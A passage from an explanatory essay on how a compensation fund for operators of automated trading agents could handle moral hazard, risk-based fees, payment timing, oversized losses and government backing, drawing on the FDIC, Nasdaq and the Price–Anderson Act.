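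The main danger is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Sharing every loss equally would bring back the free-riding problem. The fund could require members to pay the first part of any loss themselves, as Aas did with his margin. It could also set contributions by testing how much each agent would sell in a crash, and refuse members that fail basic checks.

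Charging every operator the same entry fee would not work well in a voluntary fund. If half the operators each cause an average of £2,000 of harm a year and the other half £20,000, a fee of £11,000 covers the total. But the safer half would save money by leaving, and the fee would then have to rise to £20,000. Either fees must reflect risk or membership must be compulsory. New members might also contribute to the reserves that earlier members built, though a high entry fee would protect established operators from competition.

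The timing of payments matters more in a market than after a nuclear accident, because a fund that demands cash from its members during a crash may add to the fire sale. The FDIC avoided this by collecting its first instalment in June 2024, 15 months after the banks failed, whereas Nasdaq's members had from Thursday to Monday to pay.

The fund could also face a far larger loss than planned. If it has £300 million and claims reach £10 billion, it can pay only 3p in the pound. It could pay people like the café owner first, then use whatever remains for traders, who chose to take a risk. Requiring members to contribute without limit would cover more of the claims, but could bankrupt careful operators and spread the failure.

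### Should the public stand behind the fund?

If the crash comes in the third year, the fund has £45 million and owes £300 million. The government could lend the remaining £255 million, and the operators' contributions would repay it over the next 17 years, or longer if the loan carries interest. A private lender might make the same loan in normal times, but perhaps not during a financial crisis.

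The case for public support is stronger when a failure could spread. The Congressional Research Service notes that financial crises can cost the economy far more than protecting a failed bank's depositors. The 2023 rescue may have stopped a wider run, although the other banks might have coped without it. Nobody can test which is true, and officials who fear blame for a crisis have a reason to step in too early.

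Critics of the Price–Anderson Act say its limit on liability is a subsidy. The Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and Japan's government had to help pay. If one American reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that costly, the $74 billion above the limit would amount to about $740,000 of free insurance a year, or about two-thirds of the average premium of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. An owner that doesn't pay for this risk has less reason to reduce it, and nuclear power looks cheaper than it is.

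Even without the limit, the owners could not pay $90 billion. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a reactor capable of causing billions in losses. Bankruptcy limits what the company pays, whatever the law says, so the public already carries part of the risk without charging for it. A government that backs a fund for agents could at least charge for that backing each year, with higher fees for agents likely to sell at the same time. It could also cover only outsiders' losses, leaving operators to bear their own trading losses.
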